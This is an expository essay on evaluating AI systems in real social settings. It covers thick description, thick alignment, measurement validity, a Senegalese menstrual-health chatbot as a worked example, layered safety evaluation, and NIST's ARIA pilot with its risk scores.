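# Sociotechnical and Ethnographic Evaluation of AI Systems in Real Social Settings

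## What benchmarks leave out and what thick compatibility means

Sociotechnical evaluation assesses an AI system together with the people, routines and institutions around it. It supplements the more familiar practice of publishing a model's score on a fixed set of tasks. Social scientists, designers, AI developers and public bodies carry it out where people use AI, such as in clinics, offices, schools and homes. Their methods include field trials with comparison groups, long-term observation, and audits that affected people help run.

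Test results may not settle how an AI system will fit into someone's life. *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), a recorded conversation between the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the ethics researcher Caroline Green, discusses chatbots that had probably undergone some minimum of safety testing and gave fairly reliable outputs across the expected range of inputs. People then turned to them for therapy and companionship. Nelson links some young people's attachments to chatbots with self-harm and suicide, though she acknowledges that the chatbots' role in such deaths is disputed. She gives no test scores, so we can't infer from this case how often systems that score well do harm. But a tester could check the answers to a thousand prompts without learning that a lonely teenager has come to confide in the chatbot.

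### Benchmarks, sociotechnical systems and ethnography

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a model apart from any real use. They give the model each task, compare its output with a reference answer or a marking scheme, and usually average the results. For *n* tasks the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a task, $y_i$ the model's output and $s$ the scoring rule. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, anyone can repeat the test and compare two models on it, which is hard to do by watching one clinic. But the formula has no term for the person asking, for what that person takes the answer to be, or for what colleagues and relatives do next. Benchmark designers can write some of this into the tasks, with a simulated patient for instance. They then have to decide in advance which features of the setting matter.

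The idea of a "sociotechnical" system goes back to British coal mines around 1950. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, found that mechanised mining had broken up the small teams miners relied on, and that output disappointed managers. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, describes the broader view social scientists now take, that technologies are human products whose design, ownership, circulation and use belong to wider contexts. On this view, someone evaluating an AI system also has to assess the nurse who double-checks its advice or the clerk who has learned to ignore its alerts.

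Ethnography is research by sustained presence in a setting, combining observation, conversation and interpretation. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz lists the textbook techniques: establishing rapport, selecting informants, transcribing texts, taking genealogies, mapping fields and keeping a diary. He defined ethnography by a kind of intellectual effort, "thick description", rather than by these techniques. He took the phrase from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

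### Four uses of "thick" and "thin"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle's puzzle about thought was how to describe what Rodin's *Le Penseur* is doing as he sits with his chin in his hand. On the thinnest description, he is murmuring syllables to himself. On a thicker one, he is testing whether a line of reasoning will take him where he wants to go. Ryle insisted that the thicker description does not add a second, hidden activity. Similarly, a statesman who signs a peace treaty ends a war by writing the seven letters of his surname, but he does only one thing. A thin description of the signing leaves out his purpose and the institutions that give his signature its force.

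Geertz retells Ryle's example of two boys who contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. But the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, using a socially established code, without the others present knowing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. If he practises the parody at home in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing rather than winking or parodying, though his eyelid contracts in the same way.

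Geertz extended the phrase from single acts to whole ways of life, and illustrated it with a story he recorded in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers had attacked the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen, killed two of his visitors and taken his goods. Local custom entitled Cohen to an indemnity of four or five times the value of the goods. He and the sheikh who upheld his trade pact went with armed men to seize the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks the two sides agreed on 500 sheep. When Cohen returned with the sheep, the French, who had just arrived and had officially abolished such pacts, accused him of spying, imprisoned him and took the animals. An observer who noted only movements would have recorded two seizures of sheep. Geertz finds Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation in the episode, and attributes the trouble to the collision between them.

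Geertz concluded from this that anthropologists are interpreting before they begin any analysis, because what they call their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". He thought culture is public, as a wink is, and that a person can work out its meaning from what people do and say in front of one another. He rejected the view that culture is a set of rules in people's heads that an outsider could write down and follow to pass for a native.

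In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as "courage", "brutality" and "treachery" thick because they describe and evaluate at once. The facts constrain whether the word applies, and applying it typically gives somebody a reason to act. Philosophers call "good", "right" and "ought" thin because they evaluate with hardly any description. Williams also reviewed Ryle's late papers, in the London Review of Books' *Ryle remembered*, and identified their central question as how to characterise silent reflection, a topic far from ethics. His own discussion of thick concepts bears directly on evaluation by outsiders. He argued that an observer can come to follow a community's use of a thick term, and even anticipate it, without sharing the values behind it. But the observer has to grasp imaginatively what the term is for,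 and a checklist of neutral features may not be enough to predict the next case.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer applied the words "thick" and "thin" to moralities. *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with his memory of seeing marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once, because people almost anywhere can recognise a demand for an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls this common minimum thin morality. Thick morality covers questions such as how the same marchers would later want to organise health care or schooling. The answers depend on a shared history, and outsiders have less standing to settle them. Walzer argued that people start with a thick morality and find the thin one within it in a crisis, rather than starting with the minimum and building on it.

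Writers on AI often merge these four uses, which causes confusion. For Ryle and Geertz, a thin description is one that stops too early. Thinness is not a defect in Walzer's account of morality, because strangers can share a thin morality and an evaluator may need it to object to a cruel custom. Thick description does not imply approval, since an ethnographer can describe a blood feud thickly and detest it. Williams's thick concepts do carry an evaluation, but a speaker can use one in a single word, without fieldwork.

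Developers train chatbots to be "helpful" and "honest", and critics often cite these words as examples of thin ideals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two words to introduce evaluative concepts, most of which it classes as thick. In Williams's terms, the paper has the better case, because judging that an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act served that aim. The thinness comes from a common way of measuring helpfulness, in which a rater sees two answers and clicks on the more helpful one.

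A thin evaluation, in a sense close to Ryle's, checks observable features such as accuracy or task completion against a fixed standard. A thick evaluation relies on a community's own interpretations and standards, usually reached through discussion, as in a series of workshops on AI-generated images in South Asia.

### Nelson's thick alignment

"Alignment" usually means the technical project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Nelson, who led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a time, thinks researchers now pursue this project too narrowly. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* describes the contrast she drew at Oxford between thin and thick alignment. Thin alignment encodes values in a system by technical means, which is hard and worth doing. Thick alignment uses sociotechnical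 approaches based on description and the analysis of context, including incentives, power and meaning, and these approaches "both reflect and constitute human values".

If people partly work out their values while they argue over a technology, engineers have no finished list to load into it. The lecture overview offers the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as an example of the thicker process. Nelson's team spent about a year consulting on it, holding topical round tables and setting aside two hours every Tuesday for anyone who wanted to talk, including rabbis and high-school students.

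The definition is incomplete as a criterion for evaluators because it describes ways of studying AI but gives no property that distinguishes a thickly aligned system from one that is not. Nelson does not claim that it does. In her conversation with Green, she compares thick alignment to the research on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. That research did not prevent a Chinese scientist from editing human genes, but she says it had prepared the international community to condemn him almost at once. She also explains Geertz's method as describing everything before trying to explain it. Geertz doubted that description can be a separate stage before explanation, and he warned against treating ethnography as more observational than it is. An evaluator who follows Nelson's account of the method could record a lot of detail and still produce only a thin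 description.

### Two senses of compatibility

The best-known account of compatibility between people and AI, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, uses a different idea of compatibility. It proposes three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should begin uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

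Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how researchers commonly turn observed behaviour into preferences. They assume that a person chooses option *c* with a probability

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where *U* is the person's utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to them, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks its expected value. The parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks the best option: at zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the optimum. The researcher observes choices and reasons back to *U*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chatbots, does this with people's comparisons between answers.

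Russell has a serious reply to anyone who finds this too narrow. He uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about, however far into the future, which can include the survival of a custom or how a gift comes across. On his definition, a system that offends a community's practices has failed to satisfy that community's preferences, so no separate kind of compatibility seems necessary.

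Inferring a preference from behaviour is difficult. A machine that observes a contracted eyelid cannot infer what the boy wants until it knows whether he winked, which requires knowing the local code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a preference is itself thin, because it orders two options without giving the reasons. Without those reasons, a designer can hardly predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. The researchers would rather align each AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate. This approach is closer to a community's practices, but a system might follow every written norm of its role and still strike people as out of place.

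Letters of recommendation illustrate the difference. Nelson cites the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who argue that such rituals sustain trust in institutions and that their meaning changes when a language model produces them. Even if every writer is glad to save an hour and every reader receives a fluent letter, the letter may no longer show that anyone made an effort for the candidate. An economist could model this loss as a collective-action problem using only preferences, but would first have to find out what the letters mean to the people who exchange them.

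Thick compatibility is a system's fit with the meanings, norms and practices of the affected community, which includes everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. It goes beyond satisfying people's stated preferences or completing tasks. Nelson and Green discuss an example that predates the current wave of AI, when well-meaning innovators brought laptops and iPads into New Orleans schools after Hurricane Katrina. According to qualitative research that Nelson summarises, the pupils felt that nobody had cared enough to give them teachers. They would have felt the same even if every laptop had worked perfectly.

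Software can fit a practice very well even when the practice is unjust, and an evaluator may then need Walzer's thin morality to say so. Members of a community also disagree with one another, and a single episode may involve several communities, as with Cohen's sheep. Scholars dispute whether anyone can test meaning at all. A test of thick compatibility would at least have to be one that a system could fail, and it would have to distinguish between two settings in which people do the same things with a system but understand them differently. What would an evaluator have to observe, and whose interpretation would have to count, to show that a system does not fit a community's meanings and practices even though it completes every task and its users say they are satisfied?

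## Stating the claim and choosing the method

An evaluator has to write down the exact claim that the evidence must support before choosing a method. Weerwi, a free menstrual-health app from Senegal, is a useful example because its chatbot takes on a family role. According to *Into the Logs*, a case study of work on the chatbot, a girl who opens the chat first chooses to speak with Mina, a friend who talks as an equal; Eugénie, a blunt aunt; or Yaay, a warm mother who speaks with authority.

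Someone who says this chatbot works could be making any of four claims. The task claim is that the system does its task, which here is to answer questions about periods correctly. The benefit claim is that people who use it do better than they would without it, perhaps because they see a nurse sooner. The fit claim is that it fits existing practice, such as the way girls already decide whom to ask about what. The acceptance claim is that the affected community finds it acceptable by the community's own standards, including the idea of software speaking as a mother.

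Each claim needs its own evidence, because a girl may get correct answers and not believe them, or learn a lot from a chatbot that her aunts resent. Fit and acceptance can also conflict. SenePlus' *TECH, RÈGLES ET SUIVI DU CYCLE MENSTRUEL EN UN CLIC*, a report on the app's launch, calls menstruation a taboo subject, and a chatbot that avoided embarrassing questions would fit a custom of silence. Weerwi's makers want to break that silence, so when they claim fit, they have to specify which practice the chatbot should fit (such as confiding in an aunt) and which one it should change.

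### The evidence behind claims of social benefit

Most research on AI agents for social good supports a task claim at most. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviews 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on systems that plan, coordinate or act for purposes such as health care, disaster response and better government. The papers included 5 field studies and 11 user studies, compared with 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations and 12 offline benchmarks. Only 28 reported any deployment or small-scale test. No place where the system would operate was named in 82 of the papers, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population.

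These figures describe how researchers present their work, because two language models labelled the papers from titles and abstracts. One of the reviewers checked 50 papers by hand. Field studies that appear only in the body of a paper could be missed, but even if the models missed half of all field studies, the true share would be under a tenth. Nemkova and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the strength of the claim. A benchmark can support a claim about task performance, but a claim about community benefit needs user studies, field studies or long-term evidence from deployment.

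In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployment cases, mostly from education, health care, software engineering and law, in which test results did not match usefulness. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation. They attribute the mismatch to three habits: treating a convenient measure as the quality that matters, mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one, and averaging results across groups that fare differently. A collection of failures can show that the problem recurs in several fields, but not how often systems that score well turn out to be less useful in practice.

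They propose measuring utility, which they define for a particular person, goal and setting as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

where *C* is a list of indicators of what the person can do. For Weerwi the subtraction alone would mislead, because a twelve-year-old also learns about periods from friends, lessons and her own body. The procedure therefore includes a comparison between people working with and without the system. An evaluator needs that comparison to separate the chatbot's contribution from growing up.

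### Measurement modelling, from concept to score

Femtech Insider reported that at Weerwi's launch, a manager from Apiafrique, the social enterprise behind the app, said 84% of girls and young women are not well prepared to manage their first period. To test whether the chatbot changes that figure, an evaluator has to define "well prepared". Preparedness is a construct, which means the evaluator cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from indicators. Measurement modelling sets out the steps of that inference so that others can check them.

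The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguish four levels in *Measurement Validity* (2002). For example, a study of preparedness would move through them as follows.

1. The background concept holds all the meanings people attach to the word. A teacher may mean that a girl knows why she bleeds, a mother that she can keep it private, and the girl that there is somebody she can tell.
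2. The evaluator chooses among these meanings and defines a construct. Here a prepared girl knows what is happening, has something to use and can name a person she would tell.
3. The evaluator picks indicators for each part, such as two questions about biology, a question about supplies and the name of a confidante.
4. The evaluator scores each girl, with one point for each part of the definition.

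The evaluator may also need to revise earlier steps in light of later ones. If girls in a pilot have pads at home but can't reach them during school hours, the evaluator should change the indicator and perhaps the definition.

Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the defined construct. They treat whether the definition suits the background concept as a separate question. A mother who thinks privacy is the whole point of being prepared, for example, would accept the arithmetic but dispute the definition. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply the same distinction to computing. They argue that disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes them harder for affected people to join.

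Jacobs and Wallach introduce measurement error with a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*th measurement is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. When the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches *h*. But people overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so more than women, so averaging more profiles doesn't remove the error. Similarly, if girls exaggerate what they know in front of a teacher, an evaluator can't fix the result by interviewing more girls.

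Accurate records can also produce a wrong measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding that Universal Credit, the British benefits system, calculated monthly income by adding up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support, even though both payments were recorded correctly.

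Evaluators have standard checks for each step. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists five that Jacobs and Wallach describe. For content validity, the evaluator compares the indicators with the definition, and would reject a biology quiz that left out supplies and confidantes. For convergent validity, the scores should agree with another measure of preparedness, such as a school nurse's interview. For discriminant validity, they should not mainly reflect something else, such as how well a girl reads French. For predictive validity, low scores should predict, for instance, more missed school days. For hypothesis validity, the scores should match what people already have good reason to believe, perhaps that girls with older sisters are better prepared. The evaluator also has to test reliability by questioning some of the girls again two weeks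 later.

A questionnaire that passes these checks in Dakar may not give valid results in a village two hundred kilometres away. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) stress in *The argument-based approach to validity* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score in a context of use rather than to the questionnaire. Adcock and Collier allow indicators to differ between places so that they measure the same construct. They cite a five-country study of political participation that counted party membership in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where party membership means something else. The researchers had to know what membership meant to people before they could choose the indicator. An evaluator may therefore need ethnography even to design a good questionnaire, whether or not one accepts the objection that meaning itself is not a measurable construct.

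### Two procedures for specifying context

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework prepared for a 2026 conference, divides an evaluation into six stages. Each stage produces a document that the next one starts from. The example is an imagined classroom chatbot.

1. **Contextualize:** School leaders, educators and communities say what matters to them. Evaluators turn one worry, that teachers and pupils will defer to the chatbot, into a construct called over-reliance and record it in a context brief.
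2. **Identify:** Evaluators decide what evidence they need and design scenarios and methods to collect it.
3. **Represent:** Large and varied groups of people use the system in trials, sometimes alongside automated tests.
4. **Compare:** Analysts connect what they observed to the construct, for example by recording how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes.
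5. **Learn:** Participants and other stakeholders discuss the findings, and evaluators write them up in plain language for the people who must decide.
6. **Extend:** Evaluators keep monitoring after deployment and revise the original constructs when conditions change.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) expands the opening stage into a separate procedure. A team gathers documents and interviews people about their work, including informal workarounds that no policy mentions. It sorts the interviewees' concerns into constructs, then describes how the system's behaviour might lead to observable outcomes. The resulting brief also lists what is still unknown.

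In one example, a publicly owned railway wants software to rank job applicants. The team suspects that recruiters under time pressure will accept the top-ranked names by default. Testing the software alone can't show whether this happens, so the evaluator has to watch recruiters at work. The brief also lists questions for the observer, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do.

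Neither publication reports a trial in a real deployment. Holmes and colleagues use a hypothetical railway and leave it to future work to test how well the procedure works under real limits on time, staff and money. Schwartz and colleagues hope that CIRCLE will produce evidence that is comparable across sites yet sensitive to each one, but this has not been tested so far.

The procedure also has a weakness for testing fit. Holmes and colleagues want constructs to be precise, neutral and unambiguous so that different readers interpret them alike. In their example, the question of whether the tool is shifting liability to frontline workers becomes the construct "accountability". This wording no longer suggests that the shift may be unfair. If Williams is right about thick concepts, an outsider who has only the word "accountability" may not recognize the next instance of the problem. An evaluator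 can reduce this risk by keeping people's own wording beside each construct in the brief.

### Identifying the affected community

Holmes and colleagues would consult three groups: people who shape the decision to deploy; people who will use the findings, be accountable for them or be affected by them; and people who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. Affected people can easily be left out, as happens in their own example. Job applicants, whom the software ranks but who never use it, appear in the railway's list of affected groups, but the sample brief names only recruitment staff, a hiring manager and an operations representative.

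An evaluator of the Weerwi chatbot could start by finding out who talks to girls about periods, who is expected to and who avoids it. This is a better starting point than a list of account holders. At the launch, Apiafrique's manager named parents, schools and other family members, including men, and SenePlus mentions the women educators who have to raise the subject. The evaluator should also include mothers and aunts, because the chatbot takes on their roles, as well as girls who have no phone, girls who share one with a brother, and girls who tried the chatbot and gave up. The evaluator can ask each of these people who else would mind if the chatbot got something wrong, and stop when the answers add no new kinds of people.

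For trials, Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting extra non-users and giving their responses more weight in the analysis. Doing both can overcorrect. If 30% of girls don't use chatbots but non-users make up half the sample, the evaluator should estimate the view of all girls by multiplying each non-user's response by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and each user's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Extra weight makes sense only if non-users are still under-represented after recruitment. Reporting the two groups separately as well is safer, since an average could hide that most non-users object.

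### Writing and testing Weerwi's four claims

Weerwi's makers already make claims about its fit and acceptance. The App Store page describes the app as co-created with girls, women and doctors and adapted to Africa's social and cultural context. The Dakar Institute of Technology built the chatbot and has a grant to add a language model to it. Global Grand Challenges' *Chatbot for Reproductive Health Advice for Young Senegalese Women* states that users will have a say in the design. Consulting people is a good start, but these promoters' descriptions cover the process and don't report what the people consulted concluded.

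The available usage figures don't fill the gap. Women and Gender Constituency's *Weerwi* (2023) reports 20,000 downloads of the app after twelve months, which measures reach but not how many girls opened the chat. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against basing comparative claims on data collected to run or monitor a system. They recommend an "evaluation contract", which fixes the quality of interest, the opportunities for success or failure, the setting and the comparison before anyone interprets the data.

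*Into the Logs* describes how a technical lead from Palindrome Data, which worked with the Institute on the chatbot, built a viewer in which reviewers could follow each conversation, mark it Good or Bad and add a comment. He found that the chatbot drew its health information partly from scraped web pages, with menus and repeated headers left in, in chunks that the system couldn't reliably use. This is strong evidence of a fault in how the chatbot performs its task, but a Good mark from an engineer gives little idea of how a girl reacts to an answer from "Yaay".

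The four tests that follow are illustrative. They are not a record of evaluations that Weerwi's makers have run.

The task claim could be "The chatbot gives medically correct answers to the questions girls ask, whichever character they choose." The indicator is the share of answers that two Senegalese midwives, working separately, judge correct and complete. The evaluator draws 200 questions from the logs, asks all three characters each one, and hides the characters' names from the midwives. The claim fails if fewer than 95% of answers pass, or if Yaay plays down a pain for which Eugénie recommends seeing a doctor.

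For the benefit claim, the evaluator might write: "After three months, girls offered the chatbot are better prepared than girls offered only Weerwi's printed booklet." The indicator is the preparedness score, which interviewers collect while the phone is out of reach. The method is a field trial in which the evaluator randomly assigns schools to the chatbot or the booklet and counts every girl offered the chatbot, including those who never opened it. Finding no difference between the groups would count against the claim, as would finding a gain only among girls who were already well prepared.

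The fit claim is that choosing between a friend, an aunt and a mother matches how girls already decide whom to ask, and doesn't disrupt the conversations they value. This claim needs more care, and logs can't test it. Two girls may both choose Eugénie, one because an aunt is the proper person to ask and the other because she fears the app will report to her mother, and their records would be identical. An ethnographer would spend weeks with girls, relatives and teachers. The indicators would be whom girls ask about what, how they explain their choice of character and what they do with the answers. The claim would be weaker if girls found it absurd to discuss periods with a mother, or if they routinely pretended to be someone else to get a frank answer.

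The acceptance claim could be that girls, mothers, aunts and teachers, judging by criteria they set themselves, accept software that speaks in these roles. The indicators are their criteria, their verdicts and the reasons they give. The evaluator would hold separate discussions with girls and adults, since a girl may not speak freely in front of her aunt, and would record dissent instead of averaging it into an overall verdict. If mothers judged it deceitful for a machine to call itself a mother, the claim would fail as written, even if every girl liked Yaay. The makers could then drop the character or defend a narrower claim about girls alone. The evaluator has to say in advance whose refusal would be decisive, because otherwise the makers can choose the most favourable group after seeing the results.

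Layered evaluation, which separates capability, interaction and wider impact, sorts studies by where the evaluator looks. Sorting by claim gives a more direct guide to the choice of method:

| Claim | Methods that can test it | Evidence too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the system does the task | Benchmark; expert review of real conversations | A demonstration; user satisfaction |
| Benefit: people using it do better | Field trial with a comparison group; later follow-up without the system | Benchmark scores; number of downloads |
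| Fit: it suits existing practice | Ethnography, including non-users and repair work | Usage logs; task completion |
| Acceptance: the affected community finds it acceptable on its own terms | Evaluation by criteria the community sets; participatory audit | High usage; a maker's statement that it consulted users |

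## Layered evaluation of capability, interaction and wider impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer takes in more of the setting than the one before. A midwife who marks the Weerwi chatbot's answers is evaluating its capability. Someone who interviews girls about what they did after reading those answers is evaluating human interaction, and a health ministry that tracks clinic visits across Senegal is evaluating systemic impact. The paper addresses the risks of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, but the researchers think the framework may suit other kinds of AI.

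### The three layers and system safety

At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its technical parts, such as its training data or the filters on its output. They run benchmarks, have people label outputs, or try to provoke failures. The interaction layer always involves human participants. Evaluators run behavioural experiments, study users or monitor live use to learn whether and for whom the system works at the point of use, and how it affects those people. At the systemic layer, they look for effects on institutions, the economy or the natural environment, using pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations. The wider system they study can be as small as one clinic, if the question is how AI changes the care it provides.

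Weidinger and colleagues took this approach from system safety, a school of safety engineering for which they cite the American engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods were developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. Engineers worked out how each component might fail, then added up these assessments to assess the whole system. That doesn't work when an accident comes from the way sound components interact. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a stray signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as a touchdown, shutting off the engines. Both the legs and the software had met their specifications. Similarly, a chatbot's correct description of ordinary period pain could keep a girl with endometriosis from seeing a doctor if she thinks it describes her own pain.

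Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual. Trying to make a system misbehave tests its capability, but recording how much effort this takes also tells the evaluator about interaction. People also shape capability, because developers adapt systems using labelled data, and the labellers' backgrounds and opinions affect what the system can later do.

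### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to explain what each layer adds. Their examples of harm include an AI-generated picture that spread on Twitter, led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and caused the US stock market to fall briefly.

A tester could evaluate an image generator's capability by requesting pictures of invented news events, then measuring how often it complies and how many pictures have visible flaws. For a text model, the tester would count factual errors. A bad result is an early warning, but it doesn't show whether anyone would be deceived.

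At the interaction layer, an evaluator could show people the pictures in an imitation news feed, label a random half as synthetic, and compare what people believe afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues list labelling, the user and the context among the factors that may change the result. They cite evidence that people believe synthetic misinformation more readily in video than in text. They also describe an experiment as showing that repetition made AI content more persuasive up to a point, but the experiment dates from 1980, so it can only concern persuasion in general.

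At the systemic layer, the evaluator would trace how the picture spread, which newsrooms checked it before publishing and how long a correction took. Weidinger and colleagues expect the damage to depend on a society's norms for sharing information and on institutions such as fact-checkers. A picture that few people believe can still do harm if one of them is a news editor. A capability score can therefore overestimate the damage from flawless fakes where newsrooms are careful, and underestimate the damage from clumsy ones where they are not.

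The systemic layer can also cover questions of meaning. For instance, Weidinger and colleagues suggest studying how pupils use chatbots for school assignments, and who considers which uses to be cheating. A log would contain the prompt and the essay, but not the fact that the pupil might consider the exchange tutoring while her teacher considers it fraud. An evaluator who interviews both comes close to thick description. But assigning the study to the systemic layer doesn't settle whose description should decide whether the chatbot belongs in the school.

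### What evaluators tested in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also counted the evaluations at each layer. With their reviewers, they listed every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included both datasets with a scoring rule and methods such as user studies, if a publication reported results for a generative system. Of the evaluations they found, 85.6% addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

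The method is too imprecise to justify the decimal places. Researchers at an AI company probably know the benchmark literature better than sociologists' studies of newsrooms, and their rule excluded fieldwork on earlier kinds of AI. But the imbalance is too large for these biases to explain easily. The team would have had to miss about five studies in the other two layers for every one it found in those layers to bring their combined total level with capability.

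These percentages describe the first year after ChatGPT's release and are now dated. In a more recent review of a narrower field, by Nemkova and colleagues, user and field studies together made up about 14% of the papers. The two reviews sampled different literatures, so their similar results don't establish a trend.

Even at the capability layer, the evaluations in the 2023 survey were narrow. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and 17% of the 83 concerned links between binary gender and occupation. This is partly because developers reused existing datasets. Researchers built Winogender and WinoBias to test whether language software connects a pronoun to the right person in a sentence, but developers then adopted them as general tests of bias. Prominent tests of image generators also measure bias by pairing gender with occupation. Weidinger and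 colleagues mention another test of stereotyping that included the pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", an association that does little harm. The test gave a precise score even though its designers had poorly defined what it was meant to measure.

Benchmarks still suit some questions better than fieldwork. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that recommends automated benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks. According to the guidance, they are less effective when the task is subjective or changing, or when people take part in it.

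### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine tests of software with tests that involve people in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST evaluated using three scenarios and three testing levels. Earlier NIST evaluations had concentrated on accuracy, bias or single technical capabilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

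The scenarios were everyday tasks, and NIST (2025) told testers that each stood in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, and the spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's diet, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it had to plan travel without inventing facts, which represented the risk of confident falsehoods. Every scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application may tell a user and what it must withhold. An application could violate its guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content.

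Model testing used fixed prompts. The TV Spoilers script included a request for information about the comedy *Friends* with no spoilers beyond the twenty-second episode of season four, followed by a question about Chandler's and Monica's love interests. The two get together in that season's finale, so the question tested whether the model would reveal a spoiler. All eight Meal Planner prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a wish for the meat to be as raw as possible.

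In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers, who had ordinary aims, each began by chatting with an application about a topic they chose. They then received a scenario, such as planning a meal to suit their diet, and continued until they felt they had what they needed. Both groups filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

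Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, of which 964 assessed risk. Before calibration, they found a guardrail violation in 185 of these assessments and none in 445. In 111 they couldn't tell whether one had occurred, so even a rule that NIST wrote itself left a good deal to interpretation.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes field testing as a way to investigate how people engage with AI in regular use. But according to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, the test environment only "simulates deployment contexts", whereas in a field trial people use a system in their ordinary setting. An ARIA tester could plan a dinner without shopping for it or serving it.

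### How ARIA turns answers into a risk score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in what it calls a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure and reports the results for three of the applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a higher risk that the application is not valid and reliable. Evaluators summarise the answers to each question, combine the questions into an annotator score and a user score, and average these two to get a score for the testing level. Model testing has no users, so its score is the annotator score alone. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

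For Meal Planner's field testing, annotators' labels came to 3.56 and users' answers to 2.03, which gives

$$\frac{3.56 + 2.03}{2} \approx 2.80$$

and the application's top score is

$$\max(6.30,\ 3.39,\ 2.80) = 6.30.$$

NIST published the scores below, except for the last row, which shows what averaging the three levels would have given.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
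| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Top score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

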